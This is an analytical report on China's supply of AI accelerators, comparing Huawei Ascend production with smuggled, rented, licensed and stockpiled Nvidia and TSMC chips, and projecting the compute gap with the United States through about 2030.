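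The East German comparison could still make China's position look worse than it is. Buyers of Huawei's 950DT pay about six times as much as Nvidia's customers for the same 4-bit arithmetic, not a hundred times. Huawei also makes its accelerators in volume, while East Germany had barely begun trial production. China's large home market gives its engineers more chances to improve yields, and American export controls protect that market much as distance from the coast protected Sasol's market.

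The fuel and uranium cases could make China's position look better than it is. Germany and South Africa had their own coal, the main input. China has the electricity and most of the raw materials for chips, but it depends on foreign scanners, spare parts and resist. The embargo on South Africa blocked oil but mostly didn't cover the equipment for turning coal into fuel. China faces restrictions on both chips and the machinery to make them, and the MATCH Act would tighten the restrictions on machinery. If ASML stopped servicing its scanners in China, China's position would be closer to that of a South Africa that had coal but could no longer repair its plants.

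The comparison with Oak Ridge could mislead for a similar reason. The Army could replace copper with silver because both conduct electricity well and the Treasury had plenty of silver. China can replace one EUV exposure with several immersion exposures, but it has no comparable reserve of lithography machines and cannot build more at will. Its stockpile of ASML scanners is valuable partly because it gives Chinese toolmakers time to develop replacements.

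Sasol's history also suggests that an industry built for an emergency may continue after the emergency ends. IISD describes South Africa's system of state support as highly resistant to change, and Sparks found that Sasol could still charge the import price for its petrol in 2016, more than 20 years after the oil embargo ended. Beijing might therefore keep paying for domestic chips even if Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its best ones in China again, to protect the companies it had built up and in case the controls returned.

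## Smuggling, foreign cloud, licensed imports and stockpiles compared with domestic production

Chinese companies use Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. In 2025 smugglers probably brought in almost as much computing power as Huawei made. In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were reportedly stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Foreign sources often provide better chips for less money, but either the US or the Chinese government can interrupt the supply.

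### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power. About 480,000 of the smuggled H100e arrived in 2025, compared with about 580,000 H100e from Huawei's 805,000 Ascend chips that year.

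Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 280,000 H100e left legitimate supply chains. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. In one, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers. The indictment states that $510 million of them reached China and implies that most did. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000. Most of the other cases are far smaller. In one that ended in a plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

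The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. If three quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and everything in the smaller cases reached China, the total is about 190,000 H100e, or 150,000 after removing a fifth for false or exaggerated reports. If investigators and journalists notice a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, the true total is about 600,000. It is 190,000 if they notice 80% and 1.5 million if they notice only 10%. Epoch AI's full model gives similar figures for this method, with a median of 530,000.

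The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gives 700,000 H100e. The agreement between the two methods adds only a little support for the estimate, because both use some of the same cases.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS (2025) estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Trade records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but this gap is large. C4ADS (2026),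 a research group in Washington, also found signs that universities and research institutes were acquiring restricted Nvidia chips directly, based on Chinese government records.

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed that position before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after getting the impression that the company did not want all its boxes inspected. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that the Justice Department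 is investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang also insisted that Nvidia had followed the export rules and never knowingly diverted chips. His testimony makes it harder to argue that smuggling is negligible, but it does not help in choosing between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The incentive to smuggle is strong because reselling the chips is legal inside China and the price is high. In brokers' orders, H100-class chips cost about $50,000 each. During the H20 ban in mid-2025, dealers sold about 44,000 H100e for $1 billion, or about $23,000 per H100e. These later deals were cheaper per H100e because many of the chips were B200s, which each count as about 2.5 H100s.

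Prices have since risen. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university procurement notice in October 2026 listed two H200s, which count as one H100e each, at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) apiece. It's unclear whether the two cards were smuggled, but the price shows how scarce Nvidia chips are on the mainland.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet to train or run its models. ByteDance trained its Seed models on an American company's cloud in the United States, according to Patel and colleagues, and could still rent Nvidia's best Blackwell chips in 2025 from providers such as Oracle and Google. Malaysia has become a large market for data centres of this kind.

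There is no good public total for how much computing power Chinese companies rent. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at the sites of one provider, Megaspeed, give some idea of the scale. If they were the same mix of models as the missing chips, they came to about 190,000 H100e, though not all of that necessarily served Chinese customers.

Renting also spreads the cost over several years. In the Supermicro case, the manufacturer's price for servers was about $18,000 per H100e. A cloud provider's rent would have to cover a similar sum, plus its building, power and profit.

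American rules generally allowed Chinese developers to use American chips remotely in other countries until November 2026, as long as the provider screened out sanctioned customers and forbidden uses. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complaining of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. By the time of the hearing, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already issued a rule against this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments.

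According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since November 19 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Total processing performance is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's reported cluster would exceed the threshold a hundredfold. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's work over several connected sites.

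The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned operators. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that wants to keep buying Nvidia's newest chips. But Washington could still grant licences, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19.

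### Licensed imports

Legal imports used to be China's largest source of AI chips. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Patel and colleagues, however, put Huawei's shipments at 507,000. Most of the Nvidia chips were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to stay within American limits.

The H20 shows why cost per H100e can mislead. Before the US began requiring licences for it in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e. That works out to $82,000 per H100e, the highest price of any route. Chinese companies still wanted the H20 because, although it is slow at arithmetic, it has more memory than an H100, which makes it useful for inference.

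Since then, Washington and Beijing have rarely been willing to let the same chips through at the same time:

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, freezing orders | |
| July 2025 | Tells Nvidia it will grant H20 licences | Later restricts H20 imports |
| Late 2025 | Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 | |
| January 2026 | Starts reviewing H200 applications individually | |
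| July 2026 | Has licensed a wider group of buyers | Keeps imports under scrutiny |
| August 2026 | | Approves some H200 imports case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access | Still withholds approval for large-scale H200 imports |

The January rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, limits Nvidia's H200 shipments to China to half the number it ships for use in the United States. It also bars Nvidia from diverting foundry capacity from American customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the chips had to pass through the United States and were subject to a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports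 to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). According to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), when Beijing began allowing some in, it made companies keep most of their US allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 each.

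On November 17, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25. It said it was no longer shipping those products but did not explain why. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s.

This is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s that two unnamed people described in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story. At the same price, those chips would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have sold some of them earlier or recorded some of the sales elsewhere, or the count may be too high. But even 100,000 idle H200s would match more than a tenth of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

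### The dies from TSMC

Huawei's most valuable stockpile came from TSMC. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million of 7nm wafers through the Chinese company Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. TSMC had officially made the chips for Sophgo, but analysts who took them apart found that they matched Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped the shipments and reported the matter to the authorities. It says it followed the rules, but by July 2025 it was under American investigation and faced a possible fine of over $1 billion.

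$500 million buys 50,000 wafers at $10,000 each, enough for about 4 million Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million, which implies a yield of about 72%. That is plausible for a process TSMC had been running for years. Blablová and Rahman cite a lower estimate of just over 2 million dies.

By either estimate, TSMC's dies could have supplied most of the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Those chips contained 2.0–2.2 million dies, counting one per 910B and two per 910C. If 20% of packages failed in assembly, Huawei needed 2.5–2.8 million dies. TSMC's dies could have met all of that need by the higher estimate and 70–80% by the lower. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so some of TSMC's were probably left for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected these to run out by mid-2026.

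Buying dies from TSMC was also much cheaper than any other route. Made into 910Cs, 2.9 million dies would give about 930,000 H100e, at about $540 of TSMC silicon per H100e. Packaging, a circuit board and memory bought at the international price bring the total to about $7,000 per H100e. But Huawei can't easily do this again, because Washington has tightened its checks on foreign foundries. Like the dies, Huawei's stockpiles of foreign memory and scanners are safe from new export rules but hard to replace.

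### Comparing the routes

| Route | H100e | Cost per H100e | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production | 880,000 in 2026, about 500,000 of it with Chinese memory | $14,000–75,000 to the customer | About eight months from wafer to accelerator | Loss of foreign memory, parts or servicing |
| Smuggling | 480,000 in 2025 (190,000–1.3 million) | $23,000–50,000 in known deals | Fast if a dealer has stock | Prosecutions and inspections |
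| Foreign cloud | Unknown | About $18,000 for the servers, paid as rent | Almost immediate if chips are free | Refusal of American licences |
| Licensed H20s | 220,000 up to April 2025 | $82,000 | Normal delivery times | A decision in either capital |
| Licensed H200s | Perhaps 80,000 in one quarter | $30,000–38,000, at an assumed price | Seven months from the American rule to the first reported Chinese approvals | A decision in either capital |
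| TSMC dies | Up to 930,000 in total | About $7,000 | Fast once Huawei has the dies and memory | Running out |

The costs aren't fully comparable. Some cover only the accelerator and others the whole server, and the Huawei range runs from the 950PR's March price to the 950DT's September price. Nvidia's chips also tend to do more useful work per H100e.

Chips already inside China keep working if Washington imposes a ban, but a company renting chips abroad can lose access when its contract ends. Losing access matters less for training than for inference, because the developer keeps the finished model after a training run, while inference needs chips every day. A company that loses its cloud access after training a model can still run that model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it has lost the means to train the next one.

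### Does cheaper foreign compute make domestic production pointless?

On price alone, there is a fairly good case against domestic chips. At September's price, a 950DT costs a customer about $75,000 per H100e, four times as much as Nvidia servers at the manufacturer's price. Ascend chips also use more electricity and are harder to program. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware, and Epoch AI reports that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

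But most Chinese buyers can't get Nvidia's chips at that price. On the mainland, an H200 costs almost as much per H100e as a 950DT. Foreign clouds are cheaper, but Patel and colleagues say the Chinese government won't let large amounts of data leave the country. A military could also hardly use servers in Malaysia for secret work. The foreign routes are limited in volume too, so domestic chips add to them rather than simply replacing them.

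Domestic chips also cost a state less than their price, because much of the price is Huawei's profit. Making 950DTs equivalent to a million H100s costs $12–35 billion, while equivalent Nvidia servers would cost about $18 billion. The extra cost is therefore at most about $17 billion a year, plus power and the rest of the Ascend servers. Suppose that losing foreign chips for a year would do $100 billion of damage to China's economy and security. Domestic production would then be worth its extra cost if the chance of a cut-off were above about 17% a year. A Chinese planner could easily put the chance higher, because between April 2025 and November 2026 Washington froze H20 sales and restricted foreign clouds, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s.

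Domestic chip production protects only partly against a cutoff, however, because a crisis that ended chip sales would probably also stop the supply of foreign memory and scanner parts. Chinese memory is enough for only about 500,000 H100e of Huawei's output this year, three quarters of it in 950PRs. The protection improves as Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones, but they need years of orders before they can do so.

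### What Beijing's choices suggest

If Beijing wanted only insurance, it should have allowed the H200s in. South Africa stockpiled cheap oil as well as making oil from coal, and a stockpile of chips is better than one of oil because the chips can be used while they are held in reserve. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they would add two thirds to Huawei's 2026 output. At October's mainland price they would be worth $39 billion, although the price would fall if they all arrived at once.

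One explanation is that Beijing wants to protect the market in which Huawei and SMIC learn. ByteDance, which turned to Ascends partly after losing the H20, might have bought fewer if H200s had been easy to get. For now, though, Huawei's sales are limited by memory supply rather than demand, so imports probably wouldn't reduce them much. Imports could do more harm to Huawei's software, because developers who have to use Ascends find the faults and help fix them, while those with enough H200s have little reason to. Beijing may also worry about depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, as AsiaOne suggests.

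Another explanation is that Beijing was bargaining. When it discouraged H20 purchases in 2025, Patel and colleagues suspected it might be holding out for a Blackwell chip, and predicted that it would relent once Huawei ran out of foreign memory. Washington then offered the much faster H200, and Beijing restricted that too. This is evidence against the bargaining theory but doesn't rule it out, because the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell.

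Beijing also allows some imports. Ten thousand H200s are enough for a company to do serious research and train fairly large models, but far too few to serve hundreds of millions of users. Letting companies keep the rest of their allowance outside the mainland suggests that Beijing objects less to Chinese companies using American chips than to China's own data centres depending on them. This fits ByteDance's and Tencent's stated plans to use Nvidia chips for training and Huawei chips for inference.

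Washington's new cloud rule makes that compromise harder to keep. A Chinese company that can't bring its H200s home may now need an American licence to use more than about 760 of them in a data centre abroad. If Washington refuses such licences in 2027, just as Huawei's supply of foreign memory runs out, Beijing will have to either admit the H200s or accept a real shortage. If it still keeps them out, that would be the clearest evidence yet that it values a domestic industry more than immediate computing power.

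## Whether a ceiling near 5nm widens the compute gap with the United States

Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing power could halve as a ratio while the absolute gap quadruples. China's lack of EUV machines explains only part of this lead. SMIC's processes will probably stay about half as dense as TSMC's through 2030, so changes in the gap will depend more on memory, packaging and chip stacking than on transistor density.

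### Ratios and amounts

Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output would be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

Over those two years, Huawei's yearly output of chips using Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold, from 120,000 H100e to about 1 million, while Nvidia's yearly output would grow about fourfold, from 23 million to nearly 100 million. The ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's would halve, but the difference would grow from about 23 million H100e to about 99 million.

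If Huawei produces H and Nvidia produces r times as much, the difference is H × (r − 1). When r is large, halving r shrinks the difference only if H less than doubles. If the ratio kept halving every two years after 2028, Huawei would match Nvidia's output in about 2041. That date illustrates how far away parity is even when the ratio is falling, and is not a forecast.

The ratio of 200 also leaves out Huawei's 950PR chip. If that chip's memory is Chinese, Nvidia's 2026 output is 46 times what Huawei can make without foreign memory and 26 times Huawei's total output. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026, so its overall position could worsen in 2027 even as its output from Chinese HBM catches up.

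If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth is smaller than its lead in arithmetic, and falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028. Epoch AI's breakdown shows that the arithmetic gap is wider because Nvidia also gets more arithmetic from each gigabyte of HBM. That advantage grows from 2.7 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028, while Nvidia's lead in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times to 11 times, so Huawei's main problem shifts from too little memory towards weaker chips.

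Comparing two companies also misses part of each country's output. Tencent Tech's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Huawei shipped 812,000 accelerators in China in 2025, about half of the 1.65 million from Chinese companies. The American total would rise if it included chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

### Comparing single chips

Epoch AI puts the peak 4-bit rate of Nvidia's B300 at 6.75 times that of Huawei's Ascend 950, and expects the gap between the two companies' chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The 2027 figure matches the ratio between the rate of Nvidia's Rubin, about 35,000 trillion operations a second, and the Ascend 950's 2,000 trillion.

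Huawei announced on September 17, 2026, that the Ascend 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, as Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum*. The 960PR should follow in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). If the 960DT arrives on time, Rubin will be about 9 times as fast as Huawei's best chip in early 2027, rather than 17.5 times.

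The table takes Huawei's new specifications from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) and the Nvidia figures from Epoch AI. Arithmetic rates are in quadrillions of 4-bit operations per second. The Rubin Ultra figures are estimates.

| Year | Chips compared | Arithmetic | Nvidia's lead | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950DT and B300 | 2 and 13.5 | 6.8× | 4 and 8 | 2× |
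| 2027 | Ascend 960DT and Rubin | 4 and 35 | 8.8× | 9.6 and 22 | 2.3× |
| 2028 | Ascend 970 and Rubin Ultra | 14 and 38 | 2.7× | 14.4 and 31 | 2.2× |

The apparent recovery in 2028 is partly due to the number format. *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* (Tom's Hardware) sets out the 2025 plan, in which the 970 had a 4-bit rate of 8,000 trillion operations per second and an 8-bit rate of 4,000 trillion. The new plan raises the 4-bit rate to 14,000 trillion but lowers the 8-bit rate to 3,600 trillion. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) highlights a doubling of the 960PR's expected 4-bit performance, but the chip's 8-bit rate is still 2,000 trillion. H100e depend on the 8-bit rate, so the 970 counts as 1.8 H100e, less than the 2.5 of Nvidia's B200 from 2024. Nvidia also plans to start shipping Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in 2028.

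Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, though the lag depends on the measure. Huawei's 960DT will match the H100's 8-bit processing rate more than four years after the H100 began shipping, but it will have more memory bandwidth than the B200 just over two years after that chip arrived.

### Density and package size

The next table gives density in millions of transistors per square millimetre. The figure for A16, TSMC's 1.6nm-class process, is half the density Epoch AI expects from two stacked layers. A14 is TSMC's 1.4nm-class process. N+4 and N+5 are projections.

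| Period | SMIC | TSMC | TSMC's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | N+3: 113 | N3P: 224 | 2× |
| 2028 | N+4: 138 | A16: over 250 | At least 1.8× |
| 2029–30 | N+5: 164 | A14 | About 2×, by Epoch AI's estimate |

A ceiling near 5nm would therefore keep Huawei at a disadvantage, but the density ratio would not get much worse before 2030. After that, the ratio could worsen more, because SMIC has few ways left to shrink its patterns without EUV.

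Until then, Huawei has to get most of its improvement from larger packages. Epoch AI expects the 970 to use N+4, which is only about 20% denser than N+3, yet the 970's 8-bit rate is 3.6 times the 950's. The remaining factor of three has to come from more silicon or better design. If it all came from more silicon, each package would need about 2,400 mm² of logic instead of 800 mm², and each wafer would yield about a third as many packages.

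Huawei's roadmap is less impressive than it looks for a state trying to maximise total computing power, because doubling a chip's speed by doubling its silicon doesn't increase the computing power each wafer yields. It does simplify networking, but Nvidia can also use larger packages. TSMC plans to increase their size from 5.5 times the largest area a scanner can expose at once to 14 times that area between 2026 and 2028.

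### Stacking logic dies

With LogicFolding, Huawei splits a circuit between two dies and bonds the dies face to face. The solder bumps in HBM are too large and widely spaced for this, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads directly. Some signals can then take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest path, so shortening that path can raise its speed. The chip also needs fewer buffers, which strengthen signals along long wires.

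Huawei began with a phone processor in 2026, folding only its most critical parts. It reports 54% higher density, 41% lower power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. But the chip can't deliver the power saving and the higher speed at the same time. Huawei measured the saving at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts, compared with 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts for the earlier chip. Switching power is roughly proportional to voltage squared times frequency, so these settings alone would cut it by about 39%. According to Huawei, folding lets the new chip match the old one's performance at the lower settings.

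Large AI dies are harder to stack. At a 35% yield, bonding 400 mm² dies without testing them first would turn two wafers into about 18 good stacks, or 35 dies. The same wafers would give about 100 good dies if Huawei did not stack them. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid much of this loss, but half of a divided circuit may be difficult to test by itself. Without testing before bonding, LogicFolding could give a state better chips but much less total computing power.

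Heat is another problem. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds. Stacking puts more of that heat into the same area, and heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Larger dies also make power delivery and warping harder to manage.

Huawei therefore plans to practise on phone chips for several years before using LogicFolding in the Ascend 990 in 2030. China has some advantages, since YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for flash memory and export controls don't cover most of the bonding equipment. But flash memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates defects better.

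Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4nm-class process by 2031. By its own measure, density would rise from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner use a stricter measure that gives 295 million for 2031. They think the jump in the final year implies either a third layer, some use of EUV, or much finer DUV patterning. All these figures include the transistors in every layer but the area of only one.

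Huawei's rivals can stack too, and their layers are denser. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X, a 2026 chip, reaches 460 million transistors per square millimetre, counting both layers. This may overstate its computing density, because the lower dies in AMD's previous generation handled memory and connections rather than arithmetic. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman to stack two layers made on A16 in 2028, reaching over 500 million. Huawei's unstacked 970 would have about 137 million, so stacking would increase Nvidia's density lead over it from about two times to almost four.

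### Larger systems and better software

Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link 8,192 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's current racks link 72 chips. Tencent Tech reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 broadly similar Ascend systems, but the Atlas 950 that Huawei displayed in July had only 1,024 chips. Its peak 4-bit rate is 2 million trillion operations a second, which is lower than the roughly 2.5 million trillion of a single Nvidia Rubin rack.

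All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei's full system has eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack, and the pods share the connections between them. Huawei advertises a speed of about 1 terabyte a second per chip, but that is how fast a chip can send data into the network. Data for a distant chip may arrive much more slowly.

Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement because each token uses only a few of the model's parts, called experts. Spreading the experts over many Ascends gives the model more memory, and the messages between chips are small. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Connect 2026* that Huawei designed its next system, built from Ascend 960s, to train and run models with up to 10 trillion parameters. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan thinks better systems are narrowing the effective gap, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei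 set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

Huawei can use its chips more effectively by building larger systems, but this doesn't increase the number of chips it makes. A full Atlas 950 uses 8,192 Ascend chips to match the peak arithmetic throughput of roughly 470 Rubin chips, or about seven racks.

Better software could make a larger difference because it improves every Ascend chip already in use. If it doubled the useful work each chip does, a 26-fold gap would fall to 13-fold. But Nvidia's software is also improving, and many more users are finding its faults.

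### Could production catch up?

The September roadmap shows that Huawei can design chips faster than outsiders expected, but it is weaker evidence of how many it can make. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted its supply couldn't keep up. The Straits Times reports that the company raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing scarce components.

Growth in China's memory production is a stronger reason to expect the gap to narrow. Ma reports that CXMT has begun mass-producing chips on its fifth-generation DRAM platform, although the first products are phone memory rather than HBM. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China reaches 2 million DRAM wafer starts a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100e that year, compared with about 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's output would still be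 about seven times larger, even if it stayed at its 2028 level.

At the yields used earlier, Huawei would also need about 100,000–150,000 N+3 logic wafers a month for AI alone to make 12–18 million H100e. N+4 could reduce that by a sixth if yields didn't fall. China's reported goal for 2027 or early 2028 is 100,000 advanced wafers a month for all uses.

Patel expects the supply of ASML's EUV machines to become the main constraint on America's compute growth by 2028 or 2029. ASML could make about 70 in 2026 and little more than 100 a year by 2030. The industry would have about 700 by then, up from 250–300 in early 2026. Nvidia has grown partly by taking wafers that once went to phones and computers, and Patel thinks little of that capacity is left to take. Nvidia's output may therefore grow more slowly after 2028, just as Chinese HBM becomes more plentiful.

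But this limit is still very high. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, 700 EUV machines could pattern 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. If only a quarter of that capacity went to AI, those chips would provide the equivalent of about 90 million H100s at Rubin's efficiency. The limited supply of EUV machines could stop the gap from growing and still leave Huawei far behind.

Patel thinks China's chances depend on how quickly AI becomes valuable. If American companies earn high returns soon, they can reinvest in more chips and move further ahead. If high returns don't come until about 2035, China may have time to build a complete supply chain and outproduce the West. He is confident China will make its own DUV scanners by 2030 and guesses that it could make about 100 a year. At the low productivity assumed earlier for Chinese scanners, each year's scanners could add capacity for 120,000–180,000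 7nm-class wafers a month.

This is the best argument that the gap could eventually close, because it directly addresses the shortage of machines, but it is very uncertain. Patel calls his figure for scanners a shot in the dark, and other forecasts put China's first commercially viable 7nm-capable scanner well after 2030. If the AI boom slowed, that would help China only if Beijing kept investing.

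### How much computing power is enough?

A state can do many things without as much compute as the United States, such as running existing models for a ministry or army. Patel says DeepSeek spread its model over 160 Nvidia chips when serving the public. If a copy needed the same number of Ascend chips, 10,000 of them could run about 60 copies, each serving many people at once. The copies might answer more slowly than on Nvidia chips, but many military and government tasks, such as searching documents or analysing images, could tolerate that.

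A smaller stock of chips also allows serious training, although the evidence for this is weaker. Blablová and Rahman identify iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, as the first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware. A reasoning model, Spark X1, followed a year later. Huawei has also trained models on Ascends, but the runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands for leading models. These cases show that training on Chinese chips is possible, but not that it works at the largest scale. DeepSeek's failed attempt suggests that scale and reliability are problems.

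Chinese developers' choices also suggest this. According to The Straits Times, leading Chinese labs still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training in September 2026. This may reflect convenience as well as necessity. A lab that lost those chips might accept slower training and more failed runs.

Blablová and Rahman doubted that the Ascend chips planned for 2025 could produce leading models, partly because dozens of companies shared them. A government could instead give most of a year's chips to one developer. Even half of Huawei's expected 2026 output would make a larger cluster than xAI's Colossus was at the end of 2025. Everyone else, including the companies that serve the public, would then have less computing power.

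Total computing power matters more when countries compete to run many experiments, serve customers worldwide or operate large numbers of AI agents. In early 2026, Patel expected Anthropic to have access to at least five gigawatts by the end of the year. If all of that powered Blackwell chips, it would provide the computing power of about 5.7 million H100s, more than six times Huawei's output for 2026. The true figure is probably lower because Anthropic also uses older chips. A Chinese lab with a tenth of Anthropic's computing power might train a comparable model but have too few chips left to test as many ideas or sell the model as widely.
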